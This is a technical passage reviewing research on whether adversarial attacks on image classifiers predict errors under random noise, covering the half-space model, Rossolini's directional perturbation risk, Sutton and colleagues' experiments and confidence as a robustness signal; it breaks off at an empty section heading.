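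The half-space formula can underestimate the error rate when an image has several failure regions, because an attack returns only the nearest error, while noise can land in any region. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, all at distance 0.23 and in perpendicular directions. At σ = 0.1, each boundary alone gives a 1% error rate, and together they give 8.6%, but an attack would find the same distance as for a single boundary. The formula can also overestimate the error rate. If there were a small pocket of errors at distance 0.02, it would predict 42%, even if noise almost never entered the pocket.

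Experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest that such departures matter in practice. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball around each of these images. When the ball's radius was twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, at least one random perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of the images. At ten times the length, this happened for 41% of them. If the boundary were a single flat surface as far away as the adversarial example, it would happen for about 0.003% of them even at ten times the length.

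An imperfect attack could account for part of this. The 41% would no longer be surprising if the true boundary were typically 37% closer than the attack found. This explanation is less plausible for ImageNet, where noise ten times the length of the attack's perturbation fooled a ResNet-50 on 2.5% of the images. A flat boundary would have to be about nine times closer than the attack found to produce those failures. Curvature or additional failure regions seem more likely there, although the figures can't separate these causes. The half-space formula can therefore greatly underestimate how often noise of this size causes errors, even though it describes groups of images well at the much larger noise levels that Ford and colleagues used. Checking a tiny predicted risk takes either an enormous number of random draws or importance sampling, which draws more noise near the failures and corrects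 for the oversampling.

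## Direct trials: attacks and random noise at equal magnitude

The simplest way to test whether attack success predicts noise failures is to try attacks and random noise on the same images. Rossolini did this at fixed ℓ∞ magnitudes from 0 to 25/255, with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. Sutton and colleagues instead scaled the noise for each image to the length of the attack they had found on it.

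### Up to 700,000 random draws per image

Rossolini tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using only images that the network already classified correctly. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and PGN, which adds noise at each step and favours regions where the loss is flat. For comparison, Rossolini drew T random perturbations of the same size for each image, with T doubling from 2 to 2,048 and then jumping to 700,000. An image counted as misclassified if any of its T perturbations produced a wrong label.

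On both datasets, the attacks fooled the network on far more images than random noise did, even with very many draws. Their success rates became comparable only at large magnitudes. Rossolini plots these results but doesn't give a magnitude at which the curves meet.

The strongest attacks reach their maximum success rate at small magnitudes. In Rossolini's separate benchmark of 2,000 ImageNet images, 20-step PGD fooled ResNet-50 on practically all of them at just 4/255, and FGSM fooled it on 92.9%. PGD's rate can barely rise at larger magnitudes, so any increase in the rate for noise narrows the gap. FGSM's rate fell to 90.9% at 8/255, probably because its single step was too large. Noise can therefore match FGSM's rate at a smaller magnitude than it needs to match PGD's.

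### Counting an image as failed if any draw fails

An image with perturbation risk ρ counts as failed with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^T.

This is the success rate of a blind search, which can be much higher than the rate at which noise causes errors. If ρ is 0.001, a random perturbation is harmless 999 times in 1,000, but 2,048 draws have an 87% chance of including at least one failure.

| Perturbation risk of the image | T = 2 | T = 64 | T = 2,048 | T = 700,000 |
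| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 47% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 87% | ~100% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 19% | ~100% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.006% | 0.2% | 50% |

Rossolini notes that 700,000 draws correspond to a probability on the order of one in a million, comparable to the probability of extremely rare catastrophes. In the table, the search succeeds half the time at this risk.

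Apart from sampling error, the share of images with at least one failure can't be lower than the average perturbation risk. The true gap between attack success and noise risk is therefore at least as wide as the plotted one, which makes the gap at small magnitudes more convincing.

For the same reason, we shouldn't read much into the curves meeting at large magnitudes. If a single random perturbation had a one in 100,000 chance of fooling the network on each image, a search with 700,000 draws would still find a failure for 99.9% of the images, about as many as PGD.

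The curve for T = 2 is the best guide to the average perturbation risk, because it lies between one and two times that average. The other curves give some idea of how the risk varies between images. For instance, any rise between T = 2,048 and T = 700,000 comes mainly from images with risks between about one in a million and one in a thousand.

If none of the T draws fails, the risk may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of ρ for which a run without failures has a probability of 5%, so

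(1 − ρ)^T = 0.05, or ρ ≈ 3/T.

The bound is about 4 in a million for 700,000 draws and about 0.15% for 2,048 draws. Each bound applies to a single image. If 1,000 images chosen in advance each produced no errors in 700,000 independent draws, the bound on their average risk would be about 4 in a billion. That test would take 700 million runs of the network, whereas 20-step PGD needs 20,000 gradients for the same images.

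Extra draws also reach only slightly further towards the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. On ImageNet, that part is typically 0.9% of the noise's length in the best of 2,048 draws and 1.2% in the best of 700,000. So taking 342 times as many draws has about the same effect as making the noise 40% larger.

### Noise scaled to the attack on each image

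Sutton and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 45 problems, one for each pair of classes, and trained a separate network on each. The networks averaged 94% accuracy on test images. For the attack, they computed the gradient once per image, tried 256 distances up to 5 along its direction, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 noise samples uniformly from each of four ℓ2 balls, with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that distance.

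This is a harder test for noise than Rossolini's because Sutton and colleagues' noise at the smallest radius is no longer than the shortest attack they found. With a fixed limit of 8/255, the nearest error may be many times closer than the limit, so noise of "the same magnitude" can be much longer than the smallest successful attack.

At that radius, noise almost never changed the label. In 20 of the 45 problems, it didn't change the label of a single attackable test image in 2,000 draws. The highest share of images with changed labels was 0.26%, or about four images, for birds versus cats. Even these changes may be partly due to the attack's coarse steps. The attack's shortest perturbation was about 0.02 long, so for an image much closer to the boundary than that, the noise was longer than the true distance to the boundary.

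Sutton and colleagues found a similar pattern on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), on German traffic signs, and on two pretrained ImageNet networks. The noise columns below show the share of attackable test images for which at least one of 2,000 noise draws changed the label. Figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Attackable | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
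| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

These figures also count an image as failed if any draw fails, so they overstate the risk from a single draw. Sutton and colleagues give two examples from the problem of telling aeroplanes from cats, using noise ten times the attack's length. Of the 2,000 perturbations tried on each picture, 83 changed the label of the cat (4.15%) and 4 changed the label of the aeroplane (0.2%), but both pictures count equally as failures. In that problem, noise of this size changed the label at least once for 32% of the attackable test images. The average failure rate over the attackable images would be about 1.3% if all of that 32% failed as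 often as the cat picture, and about 0.06% if they all failed as often as the aeroplane picture.

Noise of this size can change pixel values drastically. In the paper's two noisy versions of the cat, the largest change to a pixel value was more than 1.6, although the whole brightness range is 1. The researchers did not clip the values back into that range before classifying the images.

Results for individual pairs of classes varied widely around the medians. At ten times the attack's length, the share of images with a failure ranged from 4.7% for deer versus horses to 58.8% for dogs versus trucks. If boundaries were flat and the attack always found the nearest error, the same multiple would give the same risk for every pair. The distance this attack finds therefore predicts noise failures poorly, whether because the attack misses closer errors or because the failure regions differ in shape.

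Attack success doesn't predict these shares any better. In the four problems where over 99% of test images were attackable, noise at ten times the attack's length caused failures for between 5% and 19% of them. In the five problems where under 80% were attackable, it caused failures for between 28% and 59%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because successful attacks were longer on average in the second group, so the noise was longer too. The problems might rank differently under noise of one fixed size.

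### Training on random noise

If random noise seldom reaches the errors that attacks find, training on noisy images may not remove those errors either. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine of the CIFAR-10 pairs by adding fresh noise each time the network saw a training image. They drew the noise either from a cube, with a limit on each pixel value, or from an ℓ2 ball chosen to give about the same average length. These are medians over the nine pairs, on test images:

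| Noise during training | Accuracy | Attackable | Mean attack length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| Cube, up to ±0.1 per value | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| Ball, radius 3.2 | 95.1% | 96.8% | 0.56 |
| Cube, up to ±0.5 per value | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |

Training on noise clearly did not eliminate adversarial examples, and the stronger noise reduced accuracy considerably. The training may still have had some benefit. The attack could use perturbations up to a length of 5, ten times the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, so it could still succeed on a large share of images even if the nearest errors had moved much further away from them.

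Sutton and colleagues found shorter attacks after mild noise training, which seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that such training increased the distance to the nearest error. The different attack methods may explain this. Sutton and colleagues followed a single gradient direction, so their attacks could have become shorter simply because the gradient pointed more directly at the boundary. Ford and colleagues searched with PGD, which corrects its direction at every step, so their result is better evidence about distance.

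### A model with vulnerable points and harmless noise

Sutton and colleagues also built a mathematical model of an accurate classifier that is easy to attack but hard to disturb with noise. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The centres are 2g apart, and the decision boundary is flat and runs halfway between them. If the data points are spread uniformly over the balls, then

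accuracy ≥ 1 − ½(1 − g²)^(D/2)

share of points that some perturbation of length r can get misclassified ≥ 1 − ½(1 − (r − g)²)^(D/2)

error rate under noise from a ball of radius r ≤ (1 − (g/(1 + r))²)^(D/2),

for r between g and 1 + g. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about g. The noise also comes from a high-dimensional ball, so it moves a point almost parallel to the boundary.

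When D = 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, and g = 0.1, the balls overlap heavily, but the classifier gets fewer than one point in ten million wrong. Almost every point has an adversarial perturbation no longer than 0.2, while random noise from a ball of that radius causes an error in at most about 2 of every 100,000 draws. Further theorems extend the model to uneven data and to boundaries that are not flat.

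The model's resistance to noise depends on the gap g. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with half-balls that touch along their flat sides, noise caused errors at a substantial rate in any dimension. For noise of radius 1, their lower bound on that rate is about 12% when D is very large. The model is proof that a classifier can be accurate, vulnerable to attacks and resistant to noise at once, but it can't be used to estimate the perturbation risk of a real network, whose classes are not balls.

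### Random snow and optimised snow

An older comparison comes from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks not used in the classifier's training. The new attacks imitate fog, snow and JPEG compression, or cover the image with a textured pattern called Gabor noise. Each has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. Researchers can choose these settings at random or optimise them with gradients to fool the classifier.

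Kang and colleagues found that the random versions had minimal effect, while the optimised ones produced confident errors. Optimisation made the snowflakes fainter, yet they fooled the classifier better than heavy random snow. The evidence for this comparison is a set of example pictures, so it doesn't provide an error rate for random snow or fog.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the work in 2023 under the same title, with nineteen attacks. They describe the effect of the unoptimised versions as moderate, similar to that of common image corruptions. Snow and fog change many neighbouring pixels together, which may be why they do more harm than independent pixel noise. The optimised versions did far more damage, reducing an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% on clean images to an average of 1.6% under eight of the attacks.

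In the expanded benchmark, attack success also depended strongly on training. PGD at 4/255 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 38.9%. Rossolini's trial with 700,000 draws did not include an adversarially trained network, and the gap between attacks and noise could be much smaller for such a network.

### What "the same magnitude" means

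In ImageNet-UA, the size limit applies to the settings of the snow or fog, so two versions with the same limit can change the pixels by different amounts. A similar problem arises with ordinary pixel noise in ℓ∞, because this norm records only the largest change. Three kinds of noise with the same ℓ∞ size ε can have very different Euclidean lengths:

| Noise at ε = 8/255 | Length on CIFAR-10 | Length on ImageNet | Share of ε√D on ImageNet |
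| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random signs: every value moves by +ε or −ε | 1.74 | 12.2 | 1 |
| Uniform: every value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian, rescaled so that the largest change is ε | 0.47 | 2.6 | 0.22 |

Rescaled Gaussian noise is short because its most extreme value determines its ℓ∞ size. Among 150,528 Gaussian numbers, the one farthest from zero is typically about 4.6 standard deviations away. Rescaling the noise so that this value has magnitude ε reduces the standard deviation to about ε/4.6. An FGSM perturbation normally moves every value by the full ε, so it is as long as random-sign noise and about 4.6 times as long as the rescaled Gaussian noise.

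Rossolini defines perturbation risk with the rescaled Gaussian, which the paper's appendix calls a "practical and effective approximation in high dimensions" to uniform noise. The approximation is poor for length. On ImageNet, a uniform draw from the surface of the ℓ∞ cube is about 2.7 times as long as the rescaled Gaussian, because it has one value at the limit and the others spread evenly below it.

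Rossolini calls the rescaling a "projection", which in PGD means moving each point to the nearest allowed one, so the code may have done that instead. With standard Gaussian noise and a limit of 8/255, this would put about 97% of the values at the limit, making the noise almost the same as random signs.

For the trial with up to 700,000 draws, Rossolini says only that the perturbations were uniformly sampled at a fixed magnitude, so it's unclear which sampler produced the curves. The choice could shift them substantially. If failures depend mainly on the noise's Euclidean length, uniform noise at about 9/255 or random signs at about 5/255 would fool an ImageNet classifier as often as rescaled Gaussian noise at 24/255.

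The effect on the perturbation risk can be just as large. Suppose the boundary is flat and random-sign noise fools an ImageNet classifier 30% of the time. Uniform noise of the same ℓ∞ size would then fool it 18% of the time, and Gaussian noise rescaled to that size only 0.8%.

Sutton and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by drawing noise from an ℓ2 ball, where nearly every draw has a length close to the radius. They argue that the shape of the noise distribution makes little difference once the typical length is the same. Their training results support this, since noise from the small cube and from the matching ball led to similar accuracy and vulnerability. They also warn that the ℓ2 length of noise with a fixed ℓ∞ size grows in proportion to √D. Their result that noise failures vanish in high dimensions assumes a fixed ℓ2 length, so it may not carry over to ℓ∞.

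The fairest control for FGSM is noise with random signs, because it has the same size as the attack in both norms and differs only in direction. Rossolini's plot lacks this control, so part of its gap may exist because the noise was shorter than the attack. Direction alone can still produce a very large gap, since Sutton and colleagues' noise seldom fooled either ImageNet network, even when it was about ten times as long as the successful attack.

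## Sampling around an adversarial direction

An attack picks the direction of a perturbation, while ordinary random noise has a random direction. Rossolini studied the cases in between by measuring how often random perturbations that lean towards the attack's direction cause errors. If a slight lean is enough, the attack may have found a failure region that random noise could also reach. If the perturbation has to follow the attack's direction almost exactly, the adversarial example looks more like a rare extreme.

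### One parameter between noise and attack

The measurement starts from the perturbation δ that an attack has found for an image.

1. Divide δ by its Euclidean length. The result, v, is an arrow of length 1 in the attack's direction.
2. Draw a random vector ξ from N(κv, I). This means taking an independent standard Gaussian number for each pixel value and then adding κ times v.
3. Rescale ξ to the attack's magnitude r, in the norm that the attack used, and add it to the clean image.
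4. Repeat the last two steps 256 times and count the share of draws that the classifier gets wrong.

That share is an estimate of the directional perturbation risk,

R(x; v, κ, r) = Pr[ŷ(x + η) ≠ y], where η is ξ rescaled to size r.

The number κ is called the concentration. At κ = 0, the direction v has no effect, and R is the ordinary perturbation risk. When κ is very large, the Gaussian part has little effect and every draw is nearly identical to the attack, so the average of R over many images approaches the attack success rate.

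In the first version of Rossolini's paper, the formula for the third step is r · ξ/‖ξ‖_p, and the second version also describes the step as normalisation by ‖ξ‖_p. So "projection" more likely means plain rescaling, although the code may have done something different.

The cosine of the angle between a draw and the attack's direction is, on average, about

κ / √(D + κ²).

The numerator is the average extent of ξ along v, and the denominator is the typical length of ξ. Rossolini proposed the reference value κ* = D^(1/4), which is 19.7 for ImageNet and 7.4 for CIFAR-10. The expected cosine is then 0.051 for ImageNet and 0.133 for CIFAR-10, so the draws are typically 87 and 82 degrees from the attack's direction.

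In ℓ2, an ImageNet draw at κ* therefore moves about 5% of its length in the attack's direction. In ℓ∞, the attack's share is smaller because the most extreme random value determines how all the others are scaled. With plain rescaling, the draw contains an FGSM perturbation at about 1.1% of its full strength on ImageNet and 3.5% on CIFAR-10. If the limit is 8/255, each ImageNet pixel value moves less than a tenth of one brightness step in the attack's direction, and most of the random changes are much larger.

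### Scores for six attacks

Rossolini ran this measurement on 2,000 ImageNet validation images with three pretrained convolutional networks (ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and VGG-16) and one pretrained vision transformer (ViT-B). The attacks were FGSM, MI-FGSM, PGN, PGD with 5 and with 20 steps, and the new directional noisy (DN) attack. The perturbation limits were 4/255 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm, and 1.0 and 2.0 in ℓ2 norm.

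In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the average directional risk at κ*.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ResNet-50, ℓ2 2.0 | ViT-B, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-B, ℓ2 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-20 | 100% / 3.1% | 100% / 6.9% | 100% / 1.9% | 91.4% / 3.9% |
| PGN | 100% / 8.0% | 99.9% / 16.5% | 99.9% / 5.0% | 89.0% / 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% / 11.8% | 99.7% / 19.7% | 99.8% / 6.5% | 77.2% / 10.6% |
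| FGSM | 90.9% / 14.4% | 88.3% / 20.0% | 70.1% / 8.1% | 46.1% / 11.2% |
| DN | 99.5% / 17.8% | 97.3% / 26.6% | 87.8% / 8.2% | 59.5% / 14.0% |

Ranking the attacks by score almost reverses their ranking by success rate. PGD-20 fooled ResNet-50 on every image at 8/255, but only 3.1% of the draws around its directions caused an error. FGSM failed on 9% of the images and still scored more than four times as high. In all 16 combinations of network and limit, FGSM scored above every attack except DN. DN came first in 14 of them. In the other two, both on ViT-B, it tied with FGSM once and trailed it by 0.1 percentage points once. With 2,000 images, the standard error of a score can be almost a percentage point, so a difference that small means little.

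Rossolini also recorded the smallest κ at which the average risk reached 25%. For ResNet-50 at 8/255, this κ was 26 for DN, 33 for FGSM, 37 for MI-FGSM, 52 for PGN and 165 for PGD-20. ViT-B needed a stronger bias (a higher κ) for every attack, from 44 for DN to 202 for PGD-20.

The results for five-step PGD at the ℓ2 limit of 2.0 are less reliable. Five steps of 0.25 cover a distance of at most 1.25, so the perturbation either was shorter than the limit or came partly from a random start. This may be why its score on ResNet-50 was no higher at 2.0 (5.4%) than at 1.0 (5.6%).

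Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. On a ResNet-32 with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, PGD-20 fooled the network on every image but scored only 10.8% at κ*, compared with 23.1% for FGSM, 31.1% for MI-FGSM and 43% for the best version of DN. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the scores were 3.2%, 10%, 10.3% and 13%, in the same order. Scores were lower on a CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, but PGD-20 again had the lowest.

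The scores can also be used to rank the four ImageNet networks. At 8/255, nearly every attack gave VGG-16 the highest risk at κ*, followed by ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and ViT-B. FGSM's success rates gave the same order, at 96.2%, 90.9%, 83.8% and 70.1%. PGD-20's success rates couldn't separate the networks because they were practically 100% for all four. A weak attack's success rate can therefore distinguish networks that a strong attack fools almost every time. Rossolini's benchmark has no scores for κ = 0, so it is unknown whether directionless noise would rank the networks in this order.

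### Averaging gradients over noisy neighbours

DN tries to find the direction v with the highest directional risk at a user-chosen concentration κ_adv. The classifier is either right or wrong on each draw, which gives no gradient for an attack to use, so DN instead increases the average loss over several draws.

In the first step, DN takes ten random points from the ball around the clean image and averages the gradients there. In each later step, it finds the direction v of its current perturbation, draws ten vectors from N(κ_adv v, I), rescales them to the current perturbation's size and adds each to the clean image. It then averages the gradients at these ten images, adds momentum as MI-FGSM does, and moves the adversarial example by a tenth of the limit. Ten steps use 100 gradients per image, compared with 20 for PGD-20 and one for FGSM. On ImageNet, Rossolini set κ_adv to 100, which gives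 the draws an expected cosine of 0.25 with v, so most of the perturbation in the sampled images is random.

Averaging gradients over noise is an older idea. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that a network's gradient fluctuates strongly from one point to the next. They replaced it with the mean over noisy copies,

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x_t + ξ_i), with each ξ_i drawn from N(0, σ²I).

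Wu and colleagues wanted to build examples on one network that would fool another. Averaging raised the success rate of examples built on a DenseNet-121 from 50.1% to 80.6% against a ResNet-152, with 100 gradients per image in both cases. Examples built with averaging were also more likely to stay misclassified when Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to them. This test differs from Rossolini's because it adds noise to the whole attack, whereas a draw at κ* replaces nearly all of the attack with noise.

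PGN, short for "penalizing gradient norm", also samples neighbours to improve transfer between networks. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, wanted adversarial examples at which the loss is both high and flat. They maximise

J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇J(x′, y)‖₂

at random points x′ near the current adversarial example. The second term penalises steep surroundings. Its exact gradient would require second derivatives, so PGN computes the gradient at x′, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again and mixes the two. It repeats this for several neighbours and averages the results. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the neighbours came from a region up to three times the attack's limit in size.

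PGN uses noise, as DN does, but in all 16 ImageNet cases it scored below MI-FGSM, which samples no neighbours. Rossolini takes this as a reason to doubt that flatness of the loss has much to do with vulnerability to broad random noise. PGN also samples around the adversarial example, whereas DN samples around the clean image, which is where the score is measured.

DN ranks first partly because the benchmark scores attacks on nearly the quantity that DN optimises. Its score also depends on κ_adv. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, DN scored 25% with κ_adv = 10 but only 11% with κ_adv = 100, below FGSM (16%) and MI-FGSM (20%). The higher setting fooled the network on more images, 99.7% compared with 87.4%. On ImageNet, values of κ_adv below 100 gave similar scores at low κ, while values of 200 and above brought DN closer to PGD. Using more than ten steps or ten neighbours added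 little. FGSM's high scores are more surprising than DN's, because FGSM was not designed for this test.

### How close κ* is to random noise

Rossolini chose κ* to be well below √D, the typical length of the Gaussian part of a draw. On ImageNet, κ* is 19.7 and √D is 388. In the half-space model, however, whether the noise crosses the boundary depends only on its component towards the boundary, which is a single standard Gaussian number. If v points straight at the boundary, κ* shifts this number by 19.7 standard deviations.

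Rossolini's paper doesn't calculate what this does to the risk, but the half-space model makes it easy to work out. Let the boundary be flat, at distance d from the image and perpendicular to v, and measure r in ℓ2. Before rescaling, a draw extends κ + z₁ in the direction of the boundary, where z₁ is a standard Gaussian number, and its length is about √(D + κ²). After rescaling it moves the image

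r(κ + z₁) / √(D + κ²)

towards the boundary. The classifier errs when this exceeds d, so

R ≈ Φ(κ − (d/r) · √(D + κ²)).

Take an ImageNet image with a risk of 0.5 at κ*. The argument of Φ must then be zero, which makes d about 5% of r. At κ = 0, the same image has a risk of Φ(−19.67), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁶. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Other distances on ImageNet give these risks:

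| Distance to the boundary, as a share of r | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ* = 19.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 87% | ~100% |
| 2% | ~0% | 0.3% | ~100% |
| 5% | ~0% | ~0% | 61% |
| 10% | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% |

In this model, the risk at κ* switches from almost 0 to almost 1 when the boundary comes closer than about a twentieth of the attack's length. The score, averaged over many images, is therefore roughly the share of images with a boundary that close, which is nearly the success rate of the same attack at a twentieth of its size. The random part of the draw has very little effect on the score.

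A second calculation makes no assumption about the boundary. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Between N(κv, I) and unbiased noise, before rescaling, it is

2Φ(κ/2) − 1.

This distance is 0.68 at κ = 2, 0.99 at κ = 5 and within 10⁻²² of 1 at ImageNet's κ*. Rescaling can only reduce the distance, and barely reduces it in such high dimensions. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so a κ far below √D can still produce perturbations that are easy to tell apart from noise. κ would have to be below about 0.25 to guarantee that R lies within 0.1 of the ordinary perturbation risk for every failure region.

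A large total variation distance doesn't prove that the two risks differ, since the errors might be unrelated to v. But an attack chooses v because there are errors in that direction.

The missing scores for κ = 0 therefore matter a great deal. At a given magnitude, this baseline is the same for every attack because it doesn't depend on v. Biasing the noise towards an attack's direction should seldom make errors rarer, so the baseline is probably no higher than the lowest score of any attack. For ResNet-50 at 8/255, that is PGD-20's 3.1%. DN's 17.8% would then be at least 5.7 times the true noise risk, and PGD-20's score would be the closest to it. Rossolini treats a higher score as better and calls DN and FGSM more informative than PGD. DN and FGSM are better at finding directions that do harm at small strength, but that doesn't make their scores better estimates of how often noise fools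 the network.

### Why a weak attack can score above a strong one

If a network's loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so FGSM and PGD-20 would reach the same ℓ∞ perturbation and get the same score. The difference between 14.4% and 3.1% suggests that gradients change considerably within the attack's limit.

FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, which is the best guide for a very small step. Its direction suits this test because a draw at κ* moves the image only slightly in the attack's direction. PGD adjusts its direction for the full distance, and some of these adjustments may have no effect at a fraction of that distance or when random noise has moved the image elsewhere.

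The half-space formula can show how large the effect might be. If the cosine between v and the straight line to the boundary is a, then κ in the first term becomes aκ:

R ≈ Φ(aκ − (d/r) · √(D + κ²)).

Suppose the boundary is at 1% of r on ImageNet, and two attacks find directions with a = 0.5 and a = 0.1. Both attacks succeed easily, since at full size they move the image 50% and 10% of r towards the boundary. At κ*, the risk is almost 100% for the first direction and 2.8% for the second. The risk under directionless noise is 0.005%. The image, the network and the noise risk are the same for both attacks, so the scores differ only because the attacks found different directions.

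Wu and colleagues' work supports the idea that much of a raw gradient is useful only locally. They split the gradient of one ImageNet network into its average over noisy copies of the image and a remainder. A small step along either part changed that network's answer. On a second network, a small step along the average changed the answer, but even a large step along the remainder didn't.

If multi-step attacks mostly exploited such local quirks, their examples should also transfer worse than FGSM's. Wu and colleagues found that multi-step examples transferred better than FGSM's between most pairs of networks they tried, but multi-step examples built on VGG networks fooled ResNets and DenseNets less often than FGSM's did. Quirks of individual networks therefore probably explain only part of PGD's low scores.

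Rossolini reads the low scores as evidence that PGD exploits "extremely narrow angular neighborhoods", but the angles are wide. PGD-20's risk on ResNet-50 reached 25% at κ = 165, where draws are typically 67 degrees away from the attack's direction. With the ℓ2 limit of 2.0, it reached 25% at κ = 56, where draws are typically 82 degrees away. These neighborhoods are narrow only in the sense that random directions almost never fall inside them.

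A low score at κ* doesn't mean the adversarial example is an isolated point. In ℓ2, a typical ImageNet draw at κ* is 1.38r away from the adversarial example, while the clean image, which the classifier gets right, is only r away. Typical draws are closer than the clean image only when κ exceeds about 224. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter et al., 2026) found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. PGD could well find an example in such a region that still scores poorly at κ*, so the size of the region has to be measured separately.

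### Whether biased noise ranks images correctly

Even if R at κ* is far above the noise risk, it could still rank images correctly. Rossolini tested this with DN, comparing each image's risk at small values of κ with its risk at κ = 0. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was high at κ = 2 and fell sharply as κ grew, on both datasets and in both norms.

According to Rossolini, κ* lies in a range where the correlation is still relatively high but starts to drop quickly. For individual ImageNet images, however, noise sampled around the attack's directions at κ = 10, about half of κ*, often caused many errors in images that unbiased noise left largely unaffected.

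The test also used larger perturbations than most of the benchmark. On ImageNet the ℓ∞ limit was 16/255, twice the benchmark's highest, and noise of that size causes more errors. With 256 draws, an image with a risk of 0.1% has a 77% chance of producing no errors, so the ordering at κ = 0 can separate only images with a risk of roughly 1% or more.

Two measures of risk can have a high rank correlation even when their values are very different. In the half-space model, three ImageNet images with noise risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5% would have risks of 97.2%, 99.6% and 99.96% at κ = 5. The order is the same, but anyone who took the second set of figures for noise risks would think noise was nearly certain to fool the classifier on all three images.

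Rossolini anticipates some of this criticism. In the paper's appendix, Rossolini describes κ* as only a convenient reference point, "not intended to be an optimal or universal choice", and bases the conclusions on the trend across low values of κ. This is a fair defence of the comparison between attacks, since DN and FGSM lead over a wide range of κ, but it is less convincing as a link to random noise. Rossolini counts every κ far below √D as low, and within that range the half-space risk can rise from 10⁻⁸⁶ to one half. The differences between attacks also shrink as κ falls and vanish at κ = 0, the only value at which the perturbations are directionless noise. To estimate the noise risk from biased draws, a tester would have to weight each draw to correct for the bias.

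Rossolini reports no results for adversarially trained networks, so it isn't clear whether the same attacks would rank highest on them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, note that robust training makes networks closer to linear around each image. FGSM and PGD would then find more similar directions, so their scores should be closer.

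### Confidence and risk

A network's confidence is the softmax probability it assigns to its predicted class. Rossolini plotted each ImageNet image's confidence against its directional risk, using DN at 8/255. At κ = 5, most images with a risk near 1 had low confidence, and images with high confidence had risks near 0. At κ = 20, which is close to κ*, high risks also appeared among more confident predictions on ResNet-50 but stayed mostly among low-confidence ones on ViT-B. Many high-confidence images had high risks only once κ reached about 50. WideResNet-101 and VGG-16 showed a similar trend.

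Confidence is a poor guide to whether an attack can succeed, so it would be useful if it better predicted whether random noise fools the classifier. The plots give some support for this, since most images at high risk had low confidence, but a low-confidence image may still be safe. The support is also limited because κ = 5 is already a strong bias and the images were not sorted by their risk at κ = 0.

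Han and colleagues found that confidence is a poor estimate of robustness to Gaussian noise. They compared estimates with the results of classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each image on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and confidence was the least accurate. Confidence doesn't depend on the noise level, so it can't reflect the drop in robustness as noise grows. It was close to the measured robustness only for weak noise, when nearly all images kept their labels and the network happened to be confident about most of them.

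They also trained a small network to tell robust CIFAR-10 images from fragile ones, and it was 92% accurate. The same network was only 58% accurate at telling high-confidence images from low-confidence ones. This is weaker evidence against confidence, because it mainly shows that fragile images are easier to recognise by sight. Fragile images tended to have neutral colours and an object that resembled its background.

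The formula for a two-class linear classifier explains how confidence can be related to noise risk without measuring it. Let g be the gap between the two classes' scores and ‖∇g‖ the length of its gradient. Han and colleagues give the probability that the label survives Gaussian noise as

Φ(g / (σ‖∇g‖)).

Confidence depends only on the gap g. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 90%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, and the noise has σ = 0.1. If the gradient has length 5 at the first image and 20 at the second, noise changes the first image's label about 6 times in a million and the second's 14% of the time.

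## Measurements of how much space adversarial examples occupy

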